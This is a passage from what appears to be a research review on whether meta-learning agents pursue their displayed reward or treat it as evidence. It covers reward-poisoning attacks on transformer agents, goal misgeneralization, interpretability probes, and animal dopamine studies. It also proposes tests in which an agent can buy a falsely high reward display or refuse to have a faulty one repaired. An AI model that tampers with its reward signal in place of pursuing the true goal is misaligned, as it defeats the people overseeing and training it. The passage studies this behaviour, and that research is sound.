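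A second set of bandits gives more support to this explanation. They had ten actions whose payouts depended on shared features, so a reward from one action was informative about the others. The attack raised ordinary DPT's regret from 3.4 to 71.4. After adversarial training, the agent's regret was 3.9 without an attack, 5.3 with random offsets, and 2.5 with a trained attacker. The differences are small and the error margins overlap, but the agent also did better with the trained attacker than without an attack when only 10% or 20% of rewards were corrupted. The agent seems to use the displayed reward as evidence, even when it is false, rather than pursue it.

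Sasnauskas and colleagues also built an adaptive attacker, a transformer that observes the agent's past actions and true rewards and can change its attack during the trial. Training on fixed offsets gave little protection against it, with a regret of 88.1 compared with 97.9 for ordinary DPT. Training against the adaptive attacker reduced the agent's regret to 37.1 but raised its regret without an attack to 21.3. Robustness also depended on the oracle. When the researchers replaced 30% of the best actions in training with the second-best arm, regret rose from 24.2 to 41.2 under attack and from 13.0 to 25.9 without one.

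The researchers also tested a task with movement. In a 5 × 5 grid, the agent observes only its own position, and two hidden cells give rewards of 1 and 2 per step. An episode lasts 200 steps, so staying in the lower-reward cell throughout would earn 200. Ordinary DPT earned 306.8 without an attack and 143.5 under an attacker trained against it. After adversarial training, it earned 267.4 without an attack and 267.5 under the same attacker. Adversarial training therefore reduced the reward by about 13% when there was no attack. In a 3D environment where the agent had to find which of four coloured boxes gave reward, the adversarially trained agent earned 112.7 without an attack and 104.8 under attack, though results varied widely between runs.

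Adversarial training taught the agent to discount false rewards because the right answers always came from the true task. The equivalent for RL² would be to show the agent corrupted rewards while the outer loop used the true ones. Ordinary RL² training never does this, so the experiment doesn't show how an ordinary agent would treat a false reward. Such an agent might be as easy to mislead as DPT, since its best policy follows the same Bayesian logic, but this hasn't been measured.

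### An agent that ignored its rewards

In another experiment, the reward shown to the agent was accurate, but a different observation was misleading. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in a simulated 3D world to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order that changed every episode. The agent received +1 for entering the correct next sphere and −1 for entering a wrong one. It had a recurrent network and observed its own reward, following the design of Duan and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues. In training, a partner that knew the order often walked the route, then disappeared at random moments. The agent learned to follow the partner and to repeat the route alone.

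Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, described an agent that followed a partner visiting the spheres in the wrong order. The agent collected one negative reward after another and scored far lower than a random policy, which would usually earn 0 or 1, but it could still navigate around obstacles well. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Bhoopchand and colleagues found that the agent even repeated a wrong route after the partner had gone.

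This agent neither chose its actions to raise the displayed reward nor used the −1s as evidence that the route was wrong. It resembles the two-pull agent with a very reliable light, which does best by ignoring its reward. The agent had trained only with nearly perfect partners, so a partner that led it to a −1 was outside its experience. Also training the network to predict the partner's position may have strengthened its habit of following.

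The same design can produce an agent that does use its reward. When Bhoopchand and colleagues trained an agent on small, flat worlds with four spheres and kept the difficulty constant, it learned first to follow its partner, then to remember the route, and finally to find the right order by experimenting. When the partner was absent, the agent could identify the right order only from its reward. In the main experiment, an automatic procedure made the worlds harder as the agent improved, and the agent remained dependent on its partner. A random guess at the order is right one time in 12 with five spheres, versus one in three with four, so the agent also has less incentive to experiment in harder worlds.

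Some agents with a reward input are therefore likely to be unaffected by a false display. Shah et al. and Bhoopchand et al. both suggest training with a wider range of partners, including unreliable ones. An agent trained this way would have a reason to check a partner's route against its own rewards, so a false display might start to mislead it.

### What each manipulation can separate

Inverting the displayed reward tests whether an agent uses its reward input. But as the two-pull example showed, it can't distinguish reward pursuit from the alternatives when the display is the agent's only information about the goal.

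The experimenter has to give the agent another way of telling whether it has reached the goal. A maze with a visible target does this, if the display shows +1 in an empty corner and nothing at the target. Even there, one visit to the corner would prove little. An agent that uses reward as evidence has to weigh the display against what it sees, and the result depends on how much it trusts each. Suppose it has learned that displays are wrong in one trial in 100 and that targets are wrongly marked in one trial in 1,000. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, and the probability that it is the display is

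(0.01 × 0.999) / (0.01 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.99) ≈ 0.91

This agent should go to the target. If the two error rates were swapped, it should go to the corner, even though it would still be trying to reach the target.

If both signals were always right in training, the agent has no basis for this calculation. Experimenters could address this by training the agent with several other instruments, such as a compass or a map, some of which fail, while keeping the reward display accurate. The agent could then learn that instruments can be wrong without learning anything about the reward display in particular. The experimenters would then test whether it extends this caution to the display.

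An RL² agent can discover in the first episode of a trial that the corner is empty. In the second episode, an agent that uses reward as evidence should go to the target if it has learned that displays can fail, while an agent that pursues displayed reward should return to the corner.

Multiplying every displayed reward by the same positive number is a weaker test. It doesn't change the best choice for an agent that pursues displayed reward, and it shouldn't mislead an agent that uses reward as evidence. If behaviour changes, the most likely cause is that the network handles unfamiliar numbers badly.

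Adding a constant to the displayed reward can be more revealing when the agent controls how long an episode lasts. Suppose an agent in a maze earns +1 at the target and loses 0.04 per step, with episodes ending at the target or after 100 steps. Reaching the target in 10 steps earns a true reward of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the display adds 0.1 to every step, this route shows a total of 1.6, but wandering for all 100 steps shows 100 × 0.06 = 6. An agent that pursues displayed reward therefore has a reason to avoid the target, while an agent that wants to reach the target and can see it has no such reason.

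If the display is removed at test time by showing 0 at every step, a bandit agent usually receives the same input as it would in a run of losses. The two-pull agent would always switch arms and do no better than chance on its second pull. Every kind of agent that relies on the display should also do worse on bandit tasks. When the target is visible, an agent that uses reward as evidence can still pursue the target without the display, but an agent that pursues displayed reward can no longer increase it.

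The table gives predictions for idealized agents that rely on their reward input. An agent that ignores that input should behave normally in every row except the last, where it has no reason to buy anything.

| Change to the display | Reward pursuit | Reward as evidence | Fixed response rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted, with no other sign of the goal | Follows the display and loses true reward | Follows the display and loses true reward | Follows the display and loses true reward |
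| Inverted, with a visible goal | Keeps going where the display is high | Returns to the goal once it has learned that the display is wrong | Responds to each number as it did in training |
| Multiplied by a positive number | Makes the same choices | Makes the same choices | May change, if the rule depends on a fixed threshold |
| Raised by a constant, with a visible goal that ends the episode | Delays reaching the goal if this raises the displayed total | Goes to the goal | Depends on how the rule treats the new numbers |
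| Removed, with a visible goal | Has no reason to prefer the goal | Goes to the goal | Acts as it does after a run of low rewards |
| For sale at a price | Buys a higher display when the gain exceeds the price | Doesn't buy a higher display, but will pay to repair a faulty one | Buys out of habit or not at all, whatever the price |

Buying the display offers the clearest separation, because it makes the agent give up something for the number alone. Suppose that a bandit agent has found an arm that pays 1 with probability p and has n pulls left. A button costs k pulls, and afterwards every pull displays 1 whatever it really pays. Pulling the arm to the end would show an average total of np, while pressing the button would show n − k. An agent that pursues displayed reward should press when

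n > k / (1 − p)

With p = 0.9, if pressing the button uses up one pull, the agent should press it when more than 10 pulls remain. If pressing uses up three pulls, the agent should press only when more than 30 remain. Pressing the button always lowers the true reward, by kp on average, where k is the number of pulls used up.

The experiment is difficult to design because the agent has to know what the button does. One approach would be to have each real payout drop a visible token, and to include a button in training that makes every later pull pay. At test time, the button would change only the displayed number. The agent's first press would mean little, because pressing was the right choice in training. But over several rounds of the same trial, an agent that cared about the tokens could learn that the button no longer produces any, and stop pressing it. An agent that kept buying might be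 pursuing the number or following a habit. To tell these apart, the experimenter could set button prices outside the range used in training and check whether the agent stops buying at about the point the formula predicts.

A button that repairs the display would test the opposite preference. If the two-pull agent's display is stuck at 1, the agent always stays with its first arm and earns 0.5 on the second pull. A working display raises its second-pull reward to 0.82, so an agent that uses reward as evidence should give up as much as 0.32 in reward to have the display repaired. An agent that pursues displayed reward should refuse the repair even if it loses no reward by accepting, because the display already shows the highest number it can.

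## What the network's internal state represents

Besides testing agents with false reward displays, researchers have examined what networks store while they act, and a few have altered it. The three descriptions suggest somewhat different contents. An agent that uses reward as evidence should store a belief about the task, such as which arm is good or where the target is. An agent that pursues reward should store an estimate of future displayed reward and use it to choose actions. An agent that follows a fixed response rule may need to store little more than the latest events.

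These expectations overlap. A belief about the task also helps an agent that pursues reward, and an estimate of future reward helps an agent that is heading for a target, because it indicates progress. Researchers usually look for these quantities with a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a quantity from the network's activity, but a probe can pick up information that has no effect on the agent's choices. To show that the agent acts on a quantity, an experimenter has to change it inside the network and see the agent's choices change.

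### Is the hidden state a belief state?

Alver and Precup proposed that an RL² agent's recurrent layer infers which task the agent is in, and that its output layer chooses an action based on that belief. To test this, they compared the RL² agent with one that did not need to infer its task. They reset this second agent's memory after every episode but gave it the task's identity from the second episode on. They called it RL¹ because it could not learn within a trial.

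In Alver and Precup's noise-free bandit, RL¹ behaved like RL² and matched its average of 9.5. Their other test was a corridor with a goal worth +10 at either the left or the right end, and each trial had two episodes. Both agents searched for the goal in the first episode and walked straight to it in the second, with a final average of 15.5 steps. Alver and Precup concluded that RL² carries a belief about the task from one episode to the next.

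The results fit that conclusion but don't prove it. RL² receives its last action and last reward as inputs, so in this bandit it could earn its 9.5 by repeating an action after a win and switching after a loss, without using its hidden state. In the corridor, it could keep moving in the direction of its last action and turn round at an empty end. It would then search the corridor once and, after the reset, go straight towards the goal. Fixed rules like these can match the behaviour of an agent that knows the task, and Alver and Precup compared only behaviour. They did not alter the hidden state.

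They also used the belief-state view to explain failures that other researchers had reported. In one case, an RL² agent that had learned to move a simulated ant-like robot forwards could not move it backwards. They argued that the agent could not form the right belief because walking backwards was not among its training tasks. The failure is weak evidence that the agent had not learned a general procedure for raising displayed reward, since such a procedure should at least have tried other directions. But the agent may have lacked the skill of walking backwards.

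### Translating one agent's states into another's

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) examined the internal states of recurrent networks they had trained on four two-armed bandits and ten prediction tasks, such as predicting the next toss of a coin with an unknown bias. Each trial lasted 20 steps. They chose tasks simple enough that they could compute the optimal agent, whose state is only a few numbers. In a bandit that pays 0 or 1, the optimal agent counts each arm's wins and losses and uses them to look up that arm's Gittins index.

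Both the optimal agent and the network are machines that update a state after each input and produce an output from it. One machine *simulates* another if every state of the other translates into one of its own, so that the two stay in step when they receive the same inputs and always give the same outputs. If each simulates the other, they carry out the same computation. Mikulik and colleagues measured how nearly this was true in the bandits as follows:

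1. The trained network plays, and the optimal agent receives the same sequence of actions and rewards.
2. A statistical method (principal component analysis) compresses the network's state from 512 numbers to as many as the optimal agent's state has.
3. A small translator network learns from 500 trials to convert one agent's states into the other's.
4. On 500 new trials, the researchers measure the error in the translated states. They also measure how much the reward changes when the receiving agent acts from a translated state instead of the original agent acting from its own.

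They did this in both directions, for ten training runs on each task.

The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. Translating the networks' states into the optimal agents' states also worked well, and the translated states led to similar choices. When the optimal agents' states were translated into network states, the networks' outputs did not always match those of the optimal agents.

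Mikulik and colleagues think the network's state cannot be fully recovered from the optimal agent's because the network keeps distinctions that the optimal agent drops. For example, a win then a loss on the left arm gives the same counts as a loss then a win, so the optimal agent is in the same state either way. The network may be in a different state for each order, and the counts don't determine which. After 20 pulls, a two-armed bandit has 4²⁰ possible histories, about 1.1 trillion, but only 1,771 possible combinations of win and loss counts. Nothing in training pushes the network to merge histories that call for the same action.

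The translation into the network is close to an intervention. The researchers wrote the translated belief into the network's main components, set all the other components to their average values, and computed the network's output. If the network used only the counts and the translation were accurate, its choices should have been as good as before. They were worse, which suggests that the network also depends on other information in its state. A more direct test would be to write in the belief that the other arm is better and see whether the network switches.

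The experiment also shows why a successful probe can be misleading. In the bandits, the states of untrained networks often translated into the counts about as accurately as those of trained ones. A large random recurrent network sends almost every history to a different state, so a translator can recover the counts from it. Compressing the state doesn't remove the problem. In the basic bandit, the main components accounted for 97% of the variation in the network's state before training and 96% after. Across all 14 tasks, they accounted for 88% to 97% after training.

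The network's near-optimal choices make the simplest fixed rule, "repeat after a win, switch after a loss", unlikely, because that rule uses only the latest pull and doesn't earn the optimal reward in these bandits. The network must draw on a longer record of payouts, which it would need whether it treats reward as evidence or pursues reward.

### Good choices without a compact belief

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, repeated the translation test on a wider range of tasks. They compared RL² with an agent whose recurrent network learns to predict the next observation and reward, and compresses the history into a small layer. A separate policy network takes that layer as input, and only this network is trained on the return, by policy gradient.

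RL² earned close to the optimal reward in ordinary bandits, in bandits whose payouts changed during the trial, and in most versions of the Tiger problem. In the Tiger problem, an agent can listen for a tiger, for a reward of −1, before it opens one of two doors. Opening the right door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. In these tasks, RL²'s states were still further from the optimal belief states than the predictive agent's states were. An RL² agent can thus act almost optimally without a compact belief that researchers can read.

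The difference mattered more when exploration was harder. In a variant of the eleven-arm bandit, RL² learned to pull the informative arm first but did not consistently use what it revealed, while the predictive agent learned the optimal policy. When Kuo and colleagues trained both agents on a Tiger problem whose sounds were 70% reliable and tested them at 80% reliability, the predictive agent scored −15.9 and RL² −25.6.

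The predictive agent's memory is designed to use reward only as evidence about the hidden situation, so a reward can affect the agent's next action only by changing the memory's summary of that situation. Training the memory on the return as well did not bring this summary closer to the optimal belief. However, the policy network learns to act on the summary in whatever way raises the return, so the agent as a whole could still pursue reward.

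### Steering by a remembered place

In the two-room task, Wang and colleagues' network chose like a *model-based* learner, which plans by predicting where its actions lead. In *From memories to maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) examined the internal workings of a transformer and found that it was neither model-based nor model-free.

The network was trained in the same way as the DPT in the reward-poisoning experiments, on records of another agent's exploration. One set of tasks used a 5 × 5 grid, and another used tree-shaped mazes, with 127 positions in the test maze. Each task had a new reward location and new descriptions of the positions. In the grid, one reward in the record was enough for near-optimal performance. In over 60% of tests, the network also took shortcuts that were not in the record, compared with 2% for a chance policy.

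A model-free learner should hold an estimate of the future reward from each position. In the grid, Fang and Rajan could decode such an estimate, but a probe decoded straight-line closeness to the reward more accurately than the value based on the available moves. In the maze, the estimate was reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, so it could not guide the agent from further away. A planner should consult the positions between itself and the goal when it decides. When the researchers blocked the network's access to its memories of those positions, it still chose correctly.

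The researchers give a different explanation for each environment. In the grid, the network arranges its memories into a map, computes the angle from its position to the reward, and moves in that direction. Its choices got worse when the researchers blocked the second of its three layers from reading memories near the current position or the goal. In the maze, the network marks the memories that lie on the path from the entrance to the reward. If its position is on that path, it follows the path, and otherwise it goes back towards the entrance. This works because only six of the 127 positions call for a move deeper into the maze. The network's choices got worse when the researchers let the last layer read only memories from outside the marked path.

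The network's choices changed after these interventions, but the interventions control which memories it can read and do not rewrite a belief. The mechanism is close to a literal use of reward as evidence, since the reward identifies a place and the network then steers by its map or by the marked path. But the network, like the DPT, had no particular incentive to increase the reward number it was shown. An RL² agent in the same mazes might work differently.

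*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) studies an agent closer to RL². The agent is a recurrent network of 100 gated units that receives its last reward as an input and is trained by policy gradient. In each trial it finds a hidden goal in a 4 × 4 maze, then returns to the goal repeatedly from random starting points. Instead of moving, it can simulate a route of up to eight moves, which takes less of its limited time than one real move. It also learns to predict the goal's location, and the simulated route aims for the most likely one. The network then receives an input showing whether the route reached that location, and this input changes its hidden state and so its next choice.

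With its weights frozen, the agent chose to search on about 30% of steps. It therefore does the kind of search that people debating learned optimization could not find in ordinary RL² networks. The search tells the agent whether a route reaches the believed goal, but doesn't give it a predicted reward. Jensen and colleagues chose this form of feedback, so the agent is an example of how reward could serve as evidence in a planner, but it leaves open what criterion a network would develop by itself.

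### Prediction errors inside transformers

Many reinforcement learning algorithms improve an estimate of future reward step by step, using *temporal difference learning*. Let V(s) be the estimated future reward from situation s, let r be the reward for the next step, and let s′ be the situation it leads to. The *prediction error* is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If a maze agent moves from a position with an estimated value of 0.50 to one with an estimated value of 0.80, receives a reward of −0.04, and uses a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the error is −0.04 + 0.792 − 0.50 = 0.252. The step went better than expected, so the algorithm raises its estimate for the earlier position.

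Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that a simplified transformer with frozen weights can carry out temporal difference learning on the rewards in its input, with each layer performing one round of corrections. They also trained such transformers on many random tasks, and the weights converged to this method even though training optimized only the accuracy of their estimates. These transformers estimate future reward but don't choose actions, so the result shows that networks that receive reward as input can learn this method, but leaves open what an agent would use it for.

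In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for prediction errors in Llama 3 70B, a language model pre-trained to predict text. They prompted the model to maximize reward in a game where it chose left or right, entered one of two rooms, and chose again to get a reward. It often learned the best choices over 30 episodes, the first seven of which used random moves. A standard algorithm with prediction errors described its choices better than one that counted only immediate rewards.

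The researchers then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses a model's activity as features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature in block 34 of the model's 80 had a correlation of 0.58 with the algorithm's prediction errors. When they switched this feature off, the model earned less reward and its choices fitted the algorithm less well. Switching off a feature unrelated to the errors did not worsen the fit. Forcing the prediction-error feature to a strongly negative value also weakened the value and error signals that the model computed afterwards.

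Intervening on an internal variable changed the model's choices, which is good evidence that those choices depend on something like a prediction error about displayed reward. One would also expect a network that pursues reward to estimate future displayed reward and choose by that estimate. But the prompt made collecting reward the goal, so displayed reward and the goal never differed.

Two further experiments by Demircan and colleagues make it harder to equate prediction errors with reward pursuit. In one, Llama read the moves and rewards of another learner in a grid and predicted the learner's next moves. Its predictions were better with the correct rewards than with random ones, and switching off four prediction-error features made them worse. The model had no reward of its own to collect, and the rewards it read were evidence about what the learner would do. In the other experiment, the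 model read a sequence of 401 points from a random walk through a network, without any rewards. Its features still resembled prediction errors, but about which points would come up later.

### Estimates of success without a reward input

Systems that receive no reward as an input can also estimate their future reward. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, studied language models, several of which had been trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems but received no reward as an input while answering. A probe could predict to some extent whether a model's answer would be correct from its activity before it had written anything. The probe needed less than 1% of the neurons in a layer, and the researchers called these "value neurons". They also found "dopamine neurons", named after brain cells that signal reward prediction errors, whose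 activity followed sudden improvements and mistakes in the reasoning.

When Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero, accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers they tried. Factual recall hardly changed. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left accuracy on the maths problems at 74.6%. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with ones whose activity is unusually large, and zeroing those could disrupt much more than an estimate of success. Accuracy could also fall for many reasons. A more specific test would be whether lowering the estimate makes the model reconsider or try another approach, as it should if the model acts on that estimate.

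In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used a language model to help write 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives a reward of +1 or −1. They took the first paragraph after the assistant had discovered the rule and compared the activity of another model, Qwen3-8B, before and after the words that satisfied it. The average difference gave them a direction in the model's activity. On maths problems, pushing the activity one way along this direction made the model more confident and less likely to backtrack, and pushing it the other way did the opposite.

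Raising the value of one item in a list did not make the model pick that item more often. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that the direction reflects the model's confidence in its course, not how desirable an option is. Such a signal would be useful to an agent with any goal, whether a high score or a correct proof. The signal also doesn't depend on the model having just seen a high number, because the paragraphs they compared were incomplete and had not yet received their +1.

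### Information that does not reach the choice

A network's choices can differ from what a probe finds inside it. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models in a 5 × 5 grid with obstacles, where a model sees only adjacent cells. A probe of the model's activity ranked the four possible moves by how close each would bring the model to the goal. In 34% to 58% of situations, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%.

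Luo and colleagues then tried to change the model's choices. Pushing its activity along the direction the probe used to read values had small and inconsistent effects. They got better results, especially in later layers, with a direction learned by comparing the model's activity when a cell was blocked with its activity when the same cell was free. In a simulated online shop, they used the probe to detect poor choices and a direction learned in a similar way to correct them, which raised the largest model's average score from 0.358 to 0.452.

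Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found a similar gap in a language model moving through a grid with a key and a locked door. They decoded the model's belief about its situation, estimated from its choices which situations it preferred, and measured how far its action fell short of the best one given that belief and those preferences. The average shortfall fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned in writing to 0.268 afterwards, although the decoded belief about its position became less precise. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported a wall in its way and then walked into it. Inserting reasoning from a different decision redirected the model's action, but directly editing its internal activity gave little control.

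Edits to beliefs have worked better in networks whose task is to predict. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), researchers replaced a belief state inside a transformer with one from a different sequence, and its predictions moved towards those that Bayes' rule gives for the new belief. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that existing language models' predictions changed when researchers intervened on the part of the activity that held the belief. These experiments show that a network can use a belief state to make predictions, but prediction tasks have no reward to pursue.

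A similar edit could help explain an agent's behavior in the maze where the display shows +1 in an empty corner. Suppose an RL² agent keeps going to the corner even though it can see the target elsewhere. An experimenter could test whether it has mistaken the corner for the goal by overwriting its belief about the goal's location with the visible target's position, while leaving its estimate of the displayed reward in the corner unchanged. An agent that uses reward as evidence should then go to the target, while one that pursues reward should keep going to the corner. The edit would have to reach the part of the state that drives the agent's choices, and the grid experiments suggest that this is difficult. Nobody appears to have tried such an edit on an RL² agent.

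## Evidence from animals on reward as information and as reinforcement

In an RL² agent, the same reward value trains the weights and is given to the network as an input. Animals also seem to use reward in both ways, but through mechanisms that can be manipulated separately. Experimenters can stop the connections between neurons from strengthening while the neurons keep firing, or trigger the brain's reward signal when no reward has arrived.

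Much of the animal evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release in a burst when an outcome is better than the animal expected. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) describes how closely these neurons' firing resembles the prediction error δ of temporal difference learning, and how artificially stimulating them can drive learning. On the standard account, dopamine strengthens or weakens connections between neurons, so it acts as reinforcement.

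### Dopamine as the outer loop

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues proposed that the prefrontal cortex works like an RL² agent. In this theory, dopamine is the outer loop, which slowly adjusts the connections in a recurrent network over a long series of related tasks. The network includes the prefrontal cortex and some deeper brain structures. It receives information about recent actions and rewards, and its activity comes to work as a second, faster learning algorithm. The theory would explain why prefrontal neurons track recent choices and rewards, which seems redundant if dopamine does all the learning. The paper prompted the debate in *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*.

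To test the theory, Wang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on tasks from earlier experiments and then froze the weights. In one task, monkeys had chosen between two targets that sometimes gave juice. A target's chance of giving juice grew while the monkey chose the other one:

chance of juice = 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹

A target's base chance of giving juice is p₀, and n is the number of choices since the monkey last picked it. With p₀ = 0.2, the chance rises to 0.36 when n is 1 and to 0.49 when n is 2. The monkeys divided their choices roughly in proportion to the juice each target had given. After about 15,000 training trials, the frozen network did the same, even for values of p₀ not used in training. Its units encoded the last action, the last reward and the current value of a choice.

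A second simulation concerned the speed of learning. People adjust faster to new outcomes when payout probabilities change often. Wang and colleagues tested their frozen network on trials of 200 pulls, in which the probabilities held steady for 100 pulls and switched every 25 pulls in the other 100. They estimated its learning rate, α, by fitting this rule to its choices:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

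α was higher in the changeable periods, as it was in people and in the researchers' earlier bandit experiments. It was also orders of magnitude larger than the outer loop's learning rate of 0.00005. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the outer loop's rate scales changes to weights and α scales changes to an estimate of the payout. The frozen weights are better evidence of a separate learning process.

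### False dopamine signals in a frozen network

The theory requires information about reward to reach the prefrontal network, but this information need not be a number. Wang and colleagues note that any signal that reliably accompanies reward would be enough, such as the taste of juice. They also consider whether dopamine itself carries the information. If so, dopamine would both slowly change the network's connections and immediately inform it about reward.

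"Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system" simulates an experiment that Stopper and colleagues ran on rats. The rats chose between a lever that always gave a little food and a risky lever that sometimes gave a lot. When the experimenters blocked dopamine as a lever gave food, the rats chose that lever less often. When they triggered dopamine after the risky lever gave none, the rats chose it more often.

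The simulated version worked as follows:

1. Each trial had 30 pulls. The safe arm always paid 1. The risky arm paid 4 with a probability of either 0.125 or 0.5, which stayed the same throughout the trial. The agent had to pull each arm five times before making 20 free choices.
2. One recurrent network, the critic, received the true reward and estimated future reward. Another, the actor, chose the arm. It received the prediction error in place of the reward.
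3. After about 67,000 training trials with accurate signals, the researchers froze the weights and altered the prediction error that the actor received.

| Condition | Change to the actor's signal | Effect on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked risky payout | Subtract 4 when the risky arm pays | Fewer risky choices |
| Blocked safe payout | Subtract 1 when the agent pulls the safe arm | More risky choices |
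| False signal after a risky loss | Add 1 when the risky arm pays nothing | More risky choices |

The network's choices shifted in the same directions as the rats'. Its weights could not change, so the false signals must have affected its choices through its activity.

Subtracting 4 makes a risky win look like a loss. Five losses in a row are about 16 times as likely from a risky arm that wins one time in eight as from one that wins half the time. An agent that uses reward as evidence should therefore move to the safe arm, and so should one that pursues displayed reward.

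The other two changes produced combinations of action and reward that had never occurred in training, where the safe arm always gave a reward of 1 and the risky arm never did. The safe arm cannot fail under the rules of the task, so an apparent failure gives the agent no good reason to switch. The network nevertheless chose the safe arm less often, as if it favoured whichever arm had recently produced the higher signal. This is weak evidence that the network pursues reward, because a network never trained on false signals might generalize in the same way whatever its goal.

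The simulation comes close to the test Hubinger proposed a year later, and closer than the reward-poisoning experiments do, because the agent was recurrent and learned by policy gradient. However, only reward indicated which arm was better, and the critic still received the true reward.

### Blocking plasticity in mice

The theory predicts that an animal that has mastered a task can keep learning from reward without changing its neural connections. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues tested this in mice in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023). The mice licked a left or right spout for water. On each round, the chances that the better and worse spouts were loaded with water were either 60% and 10% or 52.5% and 17.5%. These chances changed without warning every 60 to 80 rounds. Over many sessions, the mice's choices came to follow recent rewards more closely.

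The researchers gave five mice a light-activated protein in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex. The protein inhibits CaMKII, an enzyme that neurons need to strengthen their connections. For 30 sessions, the researchers switched it on for three seconds after every choice. Five control mice received a harmless protein. The groups performed alike for the first five days, but the mice with the inhibitor then fell behind and were slower to use their reward history. In five other mice that had already mastered the task, the same treatment had no detectable effect.

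Silencing the region's activity produced the opposite pattern. In six expert mice, the researchers used light to silence the orbitofrontal cortex before the choice in about 13% of rounds. On those rounds, the mice hardly used past rewards to choose and fell back on a habitual preference for one side. The same light did not change the behavior of five control mice that lacked the silencing protein.

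Efficient learning across sessions thus needed changes to connections in this region, while learning within a session needed the region to be active. Mice given the inhibitor still learned, but more slowly. It is less certain that expert mice can learn within a session without any changes to these connections, because the expert group was small and the inhibitor doesn't block every kind of change.

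The mice's use of reward history largely recovered in the rounds after the silencing. An RL² agent would have to start again if its hidden state were erased, so the mice probably stored some information about recent rewards elsewhere in the brain. Hattori and colleagues suggest that other regions help to maintain and update the values based on reward history.

### Water with and without dopamine

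In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) manipulated the dopamine signal itself in mice trained on a version of the two-room task. A mouse chose left or right, which opened either an upper or a lower water port. Each choice opened its usual port 80% of the time. In most blocks, one port gave water 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the better port changed periodically.

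Across 181,323 rounds, 18 mice behaved as if they knew how the task worked. After finding water at a port that their choice rarely led to, they tended to switch to the choice that usually led there. Water at the upper port also lowered the dopamine response to the lower port on the next round. A mouse that learned the value of each port separately would not show this effect, because water at the upper port would not change its estimate of the lower port's value. The mice seem to have tracked a single hidden fact, which port was currently better. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* reports a similar result for mice in a two-armed bandit, where models with Bayesian beliefs best explained both choices and dopamine release.

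The researchers then used light to activate dopamine neurons in seven mice and inhibit them in another seven, with five control mice for each group. They did this on a quarter of rounds, either just after the left-or-right choice or when the mouse learned the outcome.

| Manipulation | Effect on the next left-or-right choice |
|---|---|
| Activation just after the choice | The mouse was more likely to repeat the choice |
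| Activation at the outcome | No detectable effect; the data were about 21 times as likely if it did nothing as if it acted like water |
| Inhibition at the outcome | No detectable effect; the data were about 16 times as likely if it did nothing |

The manipulations did work in simpler settings. Mice poked a port more often when doing so activated their dopamine neurons, and inhibiting these neurons made the mice less likely to repeat the action they had just taken.

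A dopamine burst seems to strengthen whatever the animal has just done. When the outcome arrives, the mouse has just poked the upper or lower port, and strengthening that poke doesn't affect whether it goes left or right on the next round. Water does affect the next choice, because the mouse learns from it which port is better.

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues reproduced these results with a two-part model. A recurrent network, representing the cortex, learned to predict the next observation. A separate network, representing deeper structures called the basal ganglia, learned values and actions from prediction errors. In the model, a simulated dopamine burst changed the weights of the second network but not the activity of the first.

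At least for this task, these findings count against the version of the 2018 theory in which dopamine supplies the reward input. In that simulation, a false signal at the outcome changed later choices. The findings are compatible with the version in which reward reaches the network through the senses, since the mice heard a sound that signaled the outcome and then tasted the water. Ordinary reinforcement could explain the results of Stopper and colleagues, because a rat learns the outcome soon after it presses the lever.

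An animal can use reward as information and still want it. The mice were thirsty, and they worked out which port was better in order to get water. The experiment separates information from reinforcement, which is different from separating the use of reward as evidence from the pursuit of reward. Poking a port for dopamine alone looks more like pursuing the training signal. But the mice's neural connections could still change, so each dopamine burst may have strengthened the habit of poking without the mouse expecting or wanting another burst.

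### When a reward is a reason to leave

In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) changed what a reward implied about the future. Four rats searched for food in a maze with three patches, each with two food ports. At first, the chance of food at each port was stable for long periods. The researchers then added a rule that staying in a patch lowered the chance of food at its ports, and going to another patch restored it.

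At first, the rats tended to stay in a patch until the food ran out. After several days, they left more often right after a reward. They would visit a poorer patch briefly and then return to the best one, even if the poorer patch had just rewarded them. A rule of repeating whichever choice was just rewarded cannot explain this behavior.

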